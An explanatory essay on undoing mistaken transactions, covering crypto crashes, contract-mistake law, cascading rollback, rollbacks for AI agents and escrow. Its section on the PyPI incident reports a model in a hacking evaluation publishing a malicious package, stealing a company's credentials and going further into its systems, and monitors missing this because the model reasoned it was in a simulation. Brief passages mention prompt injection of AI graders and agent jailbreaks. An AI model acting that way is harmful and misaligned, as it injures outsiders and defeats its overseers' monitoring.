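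The standard has a published prototype, and a follow-up, *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (2023), proposed markets where people could swap recent tokens for settled ones to address the delay. But no widely used token appears to have adopted the standard. The advantage of instant swaps exists only once other tokens are reversible, so the first token to adopt it would face the delay alone.

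### The crash of October 2025

Most trading on crypto exchanges is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Traders hold them with a small deposit. When the deposit runs low, a program closes the position without anyone's approval. This is called liquidation.

Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and buys contracts on 0.1 bitcoin at $100,000, a position of $10,000. The exchange liquidates him when what remains of his deposit falls to 1 per cent of the position's value. If P is the price of bitcoin, that happens when

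1,000 + 0.1 × (P − 100,000) = 0.01 × 0.1 × P

which gives a price of about $90,909. The program then sells for whatever it can get. If it gets only $89,000, he has lost $1,100, and the exchange's insurance fund pays the $100 that his deposit doesn't cover.

If the fund is empty, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging. It picks a trader who has bet on a fall and closes her position against the losing trader's, often at $90,000, the price at which his deposit is used up. She keeps her profit up to that price but loses the position. If it was a hedge for bitcoin she owned, she is now exposed to the rest of the fall, much like the share buyers whose hedged purchases an exchange cancels.

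On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced large new tariffs on Chinese goods. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the crash to 20:50 UTC. Exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of positions in 24 hours, the most ever in a day, and bitcoin fell to 18 per cent below its record high, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). The $19 billion is the size of the positions, not the traders' losses. If every trader had deposited a tenth of their position, they would have had $1.9 billion at stake in total.

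*Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes how several exchanges ran out of insurance money and used auto-deleveraging at the same time. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that one of them, Hyperliquid, closed about $2 billion of positions this way, mostly within five minutes.

Liquidations can set each other off, as stop orders do. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* describes this as subcritical branching, in which each liquidation triggers fewer than one other on average. If the average were 0.8, each initial liquidation would lead to an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 in total before the chain died out. That would help explain why the fall stopped without anyone halting the market.

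On Binance, bitcoin dropped from about $122,000 to $102,000 that day and was back near $113,000 by midnight UTC, recovering roughly half of the fall. Since the tariffs were real news, there was no reason to expect a full recovery. In November the price fell below $90,000.

The exchanges made no general cancellation of the liquidations, and prices rebounded anyway. As in the yen crash of 2011, the rebound did not help traders whose positions software had already closed.

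Binance compensated some customers for losses caused by its own fault. They had posted USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, and two other tokens as collateral. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Because Binance valued the collateral at its own prices, it liquidated customers who would have been safe on another exchange. For this reason, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) calls the whole episode a "collateral-depeg cascade". Binance announced about $283 million in payments within days. The rebound was already over when it offered another $400 million in vouchers and loans to other traders and firms, without accepting liability.

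Hyperliquid may have lost some business because of auto-deleveraging. The value of open positions there was still down by nearly half when *Autodeleveraging* came out in December, while the value on Binance had recovered. Many people blamed Hyperliquid for closing winning positions too aggressively, although traders may have had other reasons to leave.

### An exchange that reversed a trade

Some crypto exchanges reserve the right to cancel trades, as stock exchanges do. On 13 November 2015 a customer of Gemini, a US exchange, placed an order so large that it drove the price of bitcoin there to $2,200, about $1,800 above the market. Gemini reversed the trade. Its founders, Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, cited a clause in the user agreement that let the exchange cancel orders to keep the market fair and orderly. Their post, Winklevoss (2015), *Our Guidelines For Trade Reversals*, explains that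 they considered only whether the order had disrupted the market, not why the customer had placed it.

Gemini could do this because customers' trades change only the exchange's own books. The bitcoin stays in Gemini's wallets until a customer withdraws it, after which the exchange has no more control over it than anyone else. The founders also admitted they could not give hard rules for every case, so a seller at $1,000 that evening could not know whether the sale would stand. They promised to prevent similar trades by cancelling the rest of any order that moved the price by more than 20 per cent.

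### An AI agent that gave away its tokens

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. He told it to turn the money into $1 million, according to ForkLog. Strangers then created LOBSTAR, a coin named after the agent, and gave Lobstar Wilde 5 per cent of the supply.

Two days later a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, supposedly to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him all of its LOBSTAR, about 52.4 million coins. Estimates of their value range from $250,000 to $441,788, the figure given by HodlFM (2026).

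News reports give two explanations for why the AI agent Lobstar Wilde sent about 52 million memecoins to a user. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the agent had meant to send 52,439 coins and sent a thousand times as many. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026), a crash had wiped the agent's memory of what it already owned, so it mistook its entire holding for coins it had just bought. Anyone can verify the transfer on the blockchain, but not why the agent made it.

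The agent soon acknowledged the mistake, but Finance Magnates found no sign that anyone had reversed the transfer. The recipient sold the coins at once for only about $40,000, because there were too few buyers for that many coins. The amount was also far smaller than the amounts stolen in thefts where validators have intervened.

A four-day dispute window might have helped, since the recipient would have struggled to sell the coins before Pash could complain. Pash would still have had to convince the judges that the gift his agent signed was a mistake.

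The total value of all LOBSTAR coins fell to about $600,000 during the sale and soon rebounded to over $8 million. The agent did not benefit from the rebound on the coins it had given away.

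## Signed contracts, shipped goods and physical acts

Nobody could take back Lobstar Wilde's coins without the recipient's key. A mistaken contract is easier to unwind because at first it consists only of promises. Suppose a company wants ten office chairs and its AI agent orders 100. The company and the seller can agree to cancel the order before the seller packs any chairs. If the seller refuses, the company needs a legal ground for cancelling.

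### When a mistake undoes a contract

A mistake isn't usually enough to undo a signed contract. Courts look at what the parties appeared to agree to, because otherwise anyone who regretted a deal could claim to have meant something else.

The main exception is a mistake that the other side knew about. Suppose a dealer offers animal skins at $3 a pound when she means $3 each, and three skins weigh about a pound. A buyer who knows the trade will realise that she can't mean to sell at a third of the usual price, so he can't hold her to the offer.

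The mistake must usually concern the terms of the contract. In the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. The judges held that this belief alone did not free him from the contract, even if the farmer knew about it. He could escape only if the farmer knew that he thought the farmer was promising old oats. If the company's agent ordered 100 chairs because it misread a staff list, that mistake probably would not free the company from the contract.

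A mistake can make a contract void or voidable, and the difference matters most to later buyers. Suppose the dealer delivers the skins and the buyer resells them to a glove maker who knows nothing about the mistake. If the first contract was void, it never existed and the buyer never owned the skins, so the dealer can generally claim them from the glove maker. If it was voidable, the buyer owned the skins until the dealer cancelled the contract. A glove maker who bought them in good faith before the cancellation keeps them, and the dealer has to claim money from the buyer instead.

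### Quoine v B2C2

In April 2017 two programs traded ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided whether the exchange could undo the trades.

Quoine ran the exchange and made about 98 per cent of the market-making trades on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which stopped posting new orders. Nobody received a warning because someone had switched off the alerts. Over the next six days, traders used up the remaining orders.

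Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from the exchange Quoine. Quoine checked whether they could repay by estimating the cost of buying ether from the orders on its own book. So few orders were left that the cost looked enormous. On the night of 19 April, Quoine's software classed them as unable to repay and began buying ether for them at the best price available.

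The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software normally based prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were too few orders, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, while the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,093 bitcoin. Pulsar's account held only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had no check against spending 3,000 on Pulsar's behalf.

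At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the 13 trades that day and reversed the coin transfers. B2C2 sued and won at trial, and in February 2020 four of the five appeal judges agreed that Quoine had broken its contract.

Under Quoine's own terms, a filled order was irreversible. Four weeks before the trades, Quoine had added a page about risks to its website, which stated that it could cancel transactions at an "aberrant value". The judges held that this page was not part of the contract because Quoine had not told users it contained a new term. They also thought the clause covered only prices that differed from what a user had intended, and B2C2's price was exactly what its software was meant to produce.

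Quoine also argued that a mistake invalidated the trades themselves. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. It is voidable if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. The majority found no mistake about the terms, since both programs had worked as designed. Pulsar and Tomita had instead wrongly assumed that the exchange wouldn't fail, a mistake similar to the trainer's about his oats.

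The judges also asked whose knowledge would count if there had been a relevant mistake. Both programs were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), so the judges looked to Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program. The test was whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from that mistake. His knowledge counted from when he wrote the program until the trades happened. If he had learned of the fault on 18 April and left the program running to exploit it, B2C2 might have lost.

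Boonen had included the fallback price mainly to keep the software running when orders were scarce and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had first set it at a very high number, then lowered it to 50 and finally to 10. The trial judge called this opportunistic but not sinister. The email didn't help Quoine, because Boonen sent it after the trades.

### The dissent, and programs that are harder to predict

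The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the email was the best evidence in the case. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen had recognised a breakdown as soon as he saw the trades, so Mance considered it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the gain.

Mance would have made the trades voidable rather than void, so that courts could protect anyone who later bought the bitcoin from B2C2 at a normal price. B2C2's software might have resold it that way before anyone woke up. There was no such buyer, which made the trades easier to reverse.

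The majority's main concern was certainty. B2C2 and the other traders had agreed to let programs make their contracts without a final check by a person, and the judges saw no reason to add such a check afterwards. Mance's test seems fairer when a price is 250 times too high, but it would be harder to apply when the price is 20 per cent too high. Quoine could have avoided the problem by putting a clear cancellation rule in its terms, as the London Metal Exchange had done.

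Quoine reversed the trades without technical difficulty, but it had to pay B2C2 damages for doing so. The trial judge did not order Quoine to give B2C2 the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much that this would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

The majority's test suits AI agents less well than it suits B2C2's software. The company that trains a language model doesn't choose the prices an agent will offer, and the company that uses the agent may not know how it will respond to a strange offer. Suppose a buyer offers $20,000 for chairs worth $2,000, and the seller's agent records in its log that the buyer has probably added a zero, then accepts. No employee reads the log until the next day. If only human knowledge counts, the contract might stand, but a court could instead treat the log as the company's knowledge. The Singapore Court of Appeal also treats wilful blindness as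 knowledge, which might apply to a company that told its agent to accept any profitable offer and deliberately ignored the log.

### Rules written for automated contracts

Section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) sets a rule for people who make errors when dealing with software. Every US state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

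Suppose a woman orders 11 kettles from an online shop when she wants one. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* lets her cancel the order if the shop's software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided she reports it promptly and takes reasonable steps to return the kettles. The Maine Legislature's *§9410. Effect of change or error* also requires that she has not used or benefited from them. A shop can't remove this right in its terms, but it can avoid most such claims by showing customers a confirmation page.

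The rule may not help if her own AI agent ordered the 11 kettles, since it covers errors "made by the individual". It doesn't apply when two companies' agents deal only with each other. The outcome then depends on the ordinary law of mistake and the companies' contract, unless the error arose in transmission and one side skipped an agreed check that would have caught it.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024, addresses errors made by software. It is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide to each article.

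Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. An unexpected result is not enough to avoid this. Article 8, which countries can leave out, gives the user a limited escape. The other party can't rely on the action if both of these are true:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action;
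- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The second condition makes it hard to cancel a contract over a mistaken quantity. A seller who receives an order for 100 chairs at the normal price has little reason to suspect a mistake, even if the order would look odd to the buyer, a company with ten employees. An offer to pay $2,000 for a $200 chair is much more suspicious.

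The first condition may also cause trouble. If a provider warns that its agent sometimes makes mistakes, a seller can argue that the company should have expected this mistake. The UNCITRAL guide accepts that information about a system's design may be relevant, but notes that users might not understand it well enough for it to be decisive.

Article 8 might have helped Pulsar, because it depends on what B2C2 should have known and doesn't mention the programmer's intentions. But it doesn't apply if the parties have agreed otherwise, and B2C2 could have cited the exchange's rule that filled orders were irreversible. The article also preserves platform rules that allow cancellation.

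Companies can therefore settle much of this in their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this purpose (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026). The European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

### One wrong order, from warehouse to office

Suppose the company is bound by its order for 100 chairs at $200 each. It has no use for 90 of them, worth $18,000 new. The table uses invented costs to show how much of that value the buyer and seller together could save at each stage. Shipping the 90 chairs costs $900 each way, and checking and restocking them costs $20 a chair. A used chair sells for $80.

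| Where the chairs are | What undoing the order involves | Combined loss | Value saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the warehouse | Changing the order | Almost nothing | About 100% |
| On the truck | Shipping there and back | $1,800 | 90% |
| In the office, still boxed | Shipping both ways and restocking | $3,600 | 80% |
| In use for a month | Selling them second-hand | $11,700 | 35% |

The last figure includes the original shipping. The percentages would be very different for other goods. Fresh fish could lose all its value on the truck, while a gold bar would lose little even after a year in a safe.

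**Before dispatch.** The company can still refuse the extra chairs. If it has no right to cancel, refusing them breaks the contract, but courts seldom force a buyer to take ordinary goods. In the US, the seller can usually resell the chairs and claim any shortfall in the price, plus its costs. If the 90 chairs sell for $180 each, $20 below the contract price, the company owes $1,800 plus those costs. A seller with plenty of stock may instead claim its lost profit, because it could have supplied both customers.

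Sellers have a legal right to stop goods in transit to protect themselves against not being paid. In England and the US, a seller who learns that the buyer is insolvent can tell the carrier not to deliver. For truckloads and larger shipments, US law also lets the seller stop delivery if the buyer misses a payment due before delivery or refuses to go through with the contract. The right ends when the buyer receives the goods, leaving an unpaid seller with only a claim against a buyer who may have no money.

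A buyer that has made a mistake has no matching right. It can ask the seller to turn the truck round, but the seller can refuse or charge for doing so.

Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, and the consumer usually pays to return the goods. This right suits mistakes by AI agents well because the consumer doesn't need to prove that anyone made a mistake.

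The right doesn't cover goods that are difficult to resell, such as custom-made furniture and food that spoils quickly, or hotel bookings for particular dates. Businesses don't have the right, so the company with 90 spare chairs would depend on the seller's returns policy. US consumers generally depend on the shop's policy too, because federal law gives them no general right to return online purchases.

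A European consumer who does more than try the goods out may have to pay for the value the goods have lost. The US rule on errors no longer helps once the buyer has used the goods, because it excludes anyone who has benefited from them.

Chan and colleagues expect online merchants to resist giving customers more ways to undo agents' purchases, because unpredictable cancellations make demand hard to forecast. A seller can plan more easily if customers steadily cancel a tenth of their orders than if they cancel none for a month and then half in a single day. A fault in a popular agent could cause such a sudden wave of cancellations by affecting thousands of customers at once.

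A legal analysis on Mondaq calls a purchase "misauthorized" when a genuine agent acts within its technical permissions but outside what its user expected. The merchant may have shipped the goods in good faith, so an innocent party may have to bear the cost. The analysis recommends that the parties agree in advance who that will be, because each may otherwise hold only part of the evidence.

### Injury, lost originals and published secrets

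Suppose an AI agent controls a warehouse robot that crushes a worker's hand. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody can roll back physical harm caused by a robot. A court can only order compensation, which aims to put the worker, as far as money can, in the position he would have been in without the accident.

Money can compensate an injured worker well for some losses. Hospital bills are for known amounts, and a court can estimate lost wages from payslips. The use of a hand has no market price, so courts often look at what other people received for similar injuries. This makes awards more consistent but doesn't show that they are enough. If the worker dies, any payment goes to his family or his estate.

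Lost information is different because it can sometimes be recovered in full. If an agent deletes a museum's recording of an interview, the museum loses almost nothing if it has an exact copy. If that was the only copy, the museum could pay for another interview, unless the speaker has died. In that case, an insurer might pay the recording's market price, but the museum may never have intended to sell it, and historians still could not hear it.

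When an agent reveals a secret, however, copies make the harm harder to undo. Each copy gives another person the chance to read the secret, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. The owner of a leaked password can make it useless by changing it, but a patient can't change her medical history. A court can order a competitor to delete a stolen formula and stop using it, but it can't make the competitor's chemists forget the formula. Once the formula is generally known, it also loses trade secret protection.

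Withdrawing a message quickly still matters, because it does less harm if fewer people or programs have read it. Chan and colleagues suggest that administrators could withdraw messages that spread malicious instructions from one agent to another. This would protect agents that had not yet read them, but it would not undo what other agents had already done.

The loss from a leak can be hard to prove even when it is purely financial. Suppose an agent emails a builder's bid to a rival the day before a tender, and the rival wins by offering slightly less. If the builder had a 40 per cent chance of winning a contract worth $500,000 in profit, the leak cost it $200,000 on average. But nobody can observe that chance, and the rival may say it would have made the same offer anyway.

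Chan and colleagues also warn that easy rollbacks could make developers and users less careful about supervising agents, because somebody else would pay for mistakes. They suggest charging users insurance premiums or making them pay part of each loss. A company that must pay compensation for harm has a reason to prevent it, but that reason weakens if the possible damage far exceeds what the company owns. A firm with $200,000 and no insurance can't pay an injured worker $5 million, even if a court orders it to.

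## How later acts make an earlier one harder to undo

In the example of the 100 office chairs, the loss grew as the chairs moved and people used them. It can also grow while the chairs are still in the warehouse, because the seller and other companies act on the order.

### Cascading rollback

Database designers faced this problem decades ago. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all. Suppose one program records a delivery of 500 chairs, and a second reads the new stock figure and promises 300 to a customer. The first program then fails partway through its transaction, so the database removes its entry. Because the promise relied on that entry, the database has to remove the promise too, along with anything other programs did because of it. Programmers call this cascading rollback.

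Korth warns in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) that one failure can force a database to undo "uncontrollably many" transactions. The usual remedy, taught in the University of Washington's *Avoiding Cascading Aborts*, is to let programs read only committed data, meaning changes that the database has made permanent. The second program then has to wait until the first program's changes are committed before it promises any chairs.

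The wait is short if the first program takes milliseconds, but Korth considers it unreasonable when a transaction lasts for days. Waiting also doesn't help when a transaction passes the system's checks but somebody later finds that it was a mistake, as happened with the order for 100 chairs.

For such cases Korth proposes a compensating transaction, which offsets the bad one and leaves in place the transactions that depended on it. Suppose a customer returns something to a shop. The sale may already have led the shop's system to order new stock from a supplier and to put the customer on a mailing list. The shop has to decide whether to cancel the order and whether to keep the customer on the list. It may end up in a different position than if the sale had never happened. The computer scientist Jim Gray (1981), who compared transactions to contracts, likewise wrote that people correct a bad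 transaction with further transactions, including legal action.

Korth judges a correction by comparing its result with what the later transactions would have done if the bad one had never happened. Suppose a shop has 100 chairs and somebody records a delivery of another 100 by mistake. If customers then buy 50, subtracting the false 100 leaves 50, as if nobody had made the mistake. But suppose the shop's software halved the price because the stock looked so large, and customers bought 90. Subtracting 100 gives the correct stock of 10, but the shop has sold 90 chairs at half price instead of 50 at full price.

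### What follows from one bulk order

Suppose a company's AI agent means to order 1,000 chairs from an American furniture maker and orders 10,000. The maker's own agent starts preparing at once. (The figures are invented.)

| Minutes after the order | Act | What undoing it costs an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The maker's agent orders 9,000 extra seat mechanisms from a German factory for €360,000 | A 10% cancellation fee, about $40,000 |
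| 10 | It agrees with a bank to buy €360,000 in two months at $1.10, to protect the maker if the euro rises | $7,200 if the euro has fallen to $1.08 |
| 15 | It books freight for the mechanisms | A $3,000 deposit |
| 30 | The factory's agent orders steel cut to size | Whatever the factory loses on the steel beyond its fee |

The maker loses nothing if the buyer cancels within five minutes, but about $50,000 if the buyer cancels an hour later, even though nobody has started to build a chair. If the maker cancels the mechanisms but forgets the currency deal, it will gain or lose money as the euro's exchange rate changes.

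A database can remove every dependent transaction by itself, but no one can do that across four companies. Cancelling the chair order doesn't cancel the maker's contract with the factory. The maker may refuse to release the buyer until the factory releases the maker, and the factory may be waiting for the steel mill to release it. The buyer can't see these contracts, so it doesn't know how expensive its mistake has become. A human purchasing manager might have left the order until the next morning, but agents that respond within minutes leave much less time to cancel cheaply.

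The mistake can also remain in the memory of the agent that made it. If the agent has noted that the company needs 10,000 chairs, it may repeat the order next year. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions and commitments from one task to the next. They warn that information from a deleted record can survive in other records derived from it. Research in this area has concentrated on how agents store and retrieve information, and they call rollback "the rarest capability".

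### How fast the work grows

Suppose each act prompts b further acts in the next round. After n rounds the total, including the original order, is

1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ = (b^(n+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

If b is 1, the total is n + 1. If each reversal succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of undoing all N acts is 0.99^N.

| Acts that each act prompts | Total after 5 rounds | Chance of undoing all | Total after 10 rounds | Chance of undoing all |
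|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 94% | 11 | 90% |
| 2 | 63 | 53% | 2,047 | About one in a billion |
| 3 | 364 | 3% | 88,573 | Practically zero |

When each act prompts two more, about half of all the acts are in the latest round, so stopping the chain one round earlier roughly halves the number to undo. Making reversals more reliable is harder. For an even chance of undoing all 2,047 acts, each reversal would have to succeed about 99.97 per cent of the time.

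Undoing everything is a strict standard, though. Only about 20 of the 2,047 reversals would fail on average, and if those were small purchases, somebody could pay for them. The tiny probability of undoing everything matters more when a single failure is serious, as with a leaked medical record.

The model also assumes that the chain keeps growing at the same rate, but many real chains die out. A furniture maker with 10,000 chairs in stock doesn't need to order parts, so the chain can stop there. If each act prompts only half an act on average, the average total, including the first act, never exceeds two, however many rounds there are.

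Some later acts would have happened anyway. The furniture maker might keep the 9,000 mechanisms for other customers and order fewer next month. If each act prompts two more and one of them is useful in this way, only the other needs undoing, and the number of acts to undo after ten rounds drops from 2,047 to 11.

Netting can also reduce the work when the acts are payments, though it can't offset a freight booking against cut steel. If the 2,047 acts were all payments among 20 companies, and each pair settled only the difference between them, they would need at most 190 payments, or 20 if they all settled through a central counterparty. At the same success rate, the chance that every payment goes through would be 15 per cent with 190 payments and 82 per cent with 20.

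Reversals are rarely independent of one another. If all the acts were on a shared record, one operator might reverse all 2,047 in a single step, with the same 99 per cent chance of success as for one act. Without such a record, the acts could be hard even to find, and one bankrupt company could block dozens of reversals.

The model leaves out that other agents also respond to cancellations, which would make matters worse. A factory that loses an order for 9,000 mechanisms may cut its prices, and other companies' agents may buy in response.

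### One software package on 15 systems

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an agent's act that spread to outsiders. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 in what should have been a sealed environment. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software.

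The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check for harmful code. The package sent the company's login details to the model, which used them to get into more of the company's systems. The model did not know of the company when it published the package.

PyPI's security software removed the package automatically. That prevented further installations but didn't help the 15 systems that had already run it. A company will change stolen login details only if it knows about the theft. Anthropic discovered this incident and two others in late July, although the earliest dated from April. When Anthropic published the report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

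The chain grew less regularly than it does in the model. Publishing the package led to 15 installations, but Anthropic describes only one of them as leading to anything further.

### Why exchanges could cancel thousands of trades

After the crash of May 2010, the exchanges could cancel 20,761 trades without a separate agreement for each one because their members had already accepted rules that allowed cancellation. If each trade had needed its own agreement, some traders would certainly have refused. The exchanges acted together, cancelling the trades by agreement with FINRA, as FOW reported. Their records held the time and price of every trade, and the contracts were standard, so a single price threshold could decide thousands of cases. Settlement was still days away, so nobody had to return any shares or money.

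The exchanges also judged each trade by its own price instead of following chains of trades, and let later trades stand if their prices were acceptable. They could finish quickly because they left the losses with people in the middle of a chain, such as the buyer who had already resold his one-cent Accenture shares.

Whether agents would have the same advantages depends on where they trade.

| What the exchanges had | Agents on a single marketplace | Agents of companies dealing directly |
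|---|---|---|
| An accepted power to cancel | If the marketplace's terms provide it | Only if every contract in the chain provides it |
| One record | Yes, for deals made on the marketplace | No, each company keeps its own |
| Standard contracts | For common goods | Often not, since agents can negotiate special terms cheaply |
| Settlement still to come | If the marketplace delays payment and delivery | For goods made to order, but often not for data or instant payments |

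A marketplace could therefore copy most of what the exchanges had, but its terms would need to clearly give it the power to reverse trades. Quoine had one record and interchangeable coins, but it had to pay damages for reversing trades because its contract gave it no such power. Even with clear terms, a marketplace could cancel only trades made on it. It could cancel the order for 10,000 chairs, but not a German factory's purchase of steel elsewhere.

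### Rollbacks for AI agents

Chan and colleagues want companies to build rollbacks into the systems that agents use, along with a way to request them. The rollbacks are meant to correct agents that malfunction or are hijacked, limit harm to others, and make people more willing to let their agents trade with strangers' agents.

Chan and colleagues imagine a company run largely by agents, in which managers could reverse an agent's mistaken change to staff pay. This is the easiest case, because one company controls the records and no money has moved before payday. They argue that rollbacks are useful even if few others adopt them, unlike a communication protocol, which needs at least two users. That is true of payroll records but less true of a chain of orders, where every company has to cooperate. If half of all companies offered rollbacks, the chance that five companies in a row did would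 be about 3 per cent.

The proposal does not specify when to undo an act. In the example of one agent jailbreaking another, an independent third party decides whether to approve the request, and this could be an automatic monitoring system. Such a system would be fast and cost little to run, but an agent's account of its actions can mislead it. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

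Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In its July report, it stated that the model had believed it was in a simulation. The later assessment concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it, and that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on the model's statements. Whoever rules on a rollback request may face the same difficulty, with less time and fewer records.

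Chan and colleagues expect that reviewing requests could take a lot of human or AI labour. At $25 a review, the figure used earlier for payment disputes, reviewing 63 acts would cost $1,575 and reviewing 2,047 would cost about $51,000. A single decision covering the whole chain would cost less, but whoever made it would need authority over companies that never dealt with the original buyer.

If businesses resist rollbacks, governments could require them where the benefits are large enough, as US law does by letting cardholders dispute fraudulent charges. A law could require a furniture maker to accept a cancellation within an hour of the order, but it would be harder to justify making a steel mill take back metal it has already cut.

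Rollbacks could lead to the carelessness that Chan and colleagues fear. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of placing a mistaken order that costs $20,000 to undo. Checking its agent's orders would cost $400 a year and cut the chance to 2 per cent. The average cost of mistakes would fall from $2,000 to $400 a year, so the company should check. But if a rollback service pays the whole cost of undoing mistakes, checking saves the company nothing, and it may stop. The service would then pay an average of $2,000 a year instead of $400.

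Chan and colleagues suggest making the company pay part of each loss. Its share would have to exceed 25 per cent, or $5,000 per mistake, before checking was worth $400 a year. A fixed insurance premium would not help, because the company would pay the same whether it checked or not. A premium that rose with an agent's error rate could work, and so could limiting rollbacks to agents with a good record, which Chan and colleagues raise as an open question. Either would need data on how often each agent goes wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that this data could come from tools people use to approve or reject an agent's actions, but a company that has stopped checking would produce none.

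## Escrow, holds and settlement delay

A furniture maker that receives an order for 10,000 chairs loses nothing if the buyer cancels within five minutes, because nobody has acted on the order yet. Escrow and holds are meant to lengthen the period in which a payment can be cancelled before anyone has acted on it. In escrow, a third party or a program keeps the money until stated conditions are met. A hold is a set delay between committing a transfer and making it final, during which someone can stop it.

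### Who releases the money

Suppose a company's agent hires a translation agent to put a manual into German for $500.

1. The agents agree on the work, the price, a deadline and who will decide whether the translation is acceptable.
2. The buyer pays $500 into escrow.
3. The seller delivers the translation.
4. Whoever has the power to decide releases the $500 to the seller or returns it to the buyer.

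The payment in step 2 protects the seller from a buyer that can't pay, and the buyer from a seller that takes the money and vanishes. Most of the trouble comes in step 4, the decision to release the money. If the buyer alone decides, it can refuse unless the seller drops the price to $400, because it already has the translation. If both must agree, each can block the other, and the side that needs the cash sooner will probably give way.

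A deadline ends the deadlock but favours the side that gets the money by default. If the money returns to the buyer when nobody responds, the buyer can keep the translation and say nothing. If it goes to the seller, the seller can deliver a worthless translation late on a Friday and hope that nobody reads it in time.

An arbiter helps with both problems, but hearings cost money. Suppose a $500 job is in dispute, a hearing costs each side $60, and the seller thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. The seller then expects to net 0.7 × $500 − $60 = $290 from a hearing, so it might accept a $300 settlement even if its work was good. On a $50 job neither side would pay for a hearing, so the result depends on what happens when nobody responds.

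A program can decide whether to release a payment from escrow at almost no cost. If the buyer ordered a German translation, the program can check that the file arrived on time, has the right number of pages and is in German, but not whether the translation is accurate. An AI system could grade the translation, though a dishonest seller might hide instructions to the grader in the text.

### A draft standard for escrow between agents

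*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard escrow program for such jobs on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The buyer names an evaluator when it creates the job. After the seller submits the work, only the evaluator can release the money or refund it before the deadline. If the evaluator has done neither by then, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer, even if the seller has delivered. Nobody can appeal the evaluator's decision or this refund.

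Crapis and colleagues argue that this protects sellers who have started work, because the buyer can't withdraw the money on its own. But the standard also lets the buyer act as evaluator, and a buyer in that role can reject good work or wait for the deadline.

An independent evaluator may instead favour approval, because the example code published with the standard can pay it a percentage of the price, but only if it approves the work. At 1 per cent, the evaluator would earn $5 for approving the translation and nothing for rejecting it.

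The forum thread *ERC-8183* suggests making evaluators post a deposit, which they would lose for bad rulings, and choosing them partly at random so that buyers can't pick a friend. The deposit deters cheating only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. If one corrupt ruling in five is detected, the deposit must be more than $2,500 to deter a $500 bribe.

Crapis and colleagues also recommend using reputation, recorded in a set of public registries called ERC-8004. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied these records on three blockchains up to May 2026 and found them too easy to fake. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was less than six cents. The registry also accepts ratings far outside the usual range of 0 to 100, so one reviewer can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating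 of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

### Authorise, capture and void

Hotels and shops use a different kind of hold when they take cards. Suppose a hotel room costs $200.

1. **Authorise.** The hotel asks the customer's bank to set aside $200. The customer can't spend it elsewhere, but the hotel doesn't have it yet.
2. **Capture.** Once the hotel has provided the room, it takes the money.
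3. **Void.** If the hotel can't provide the room, it releases the money instead.

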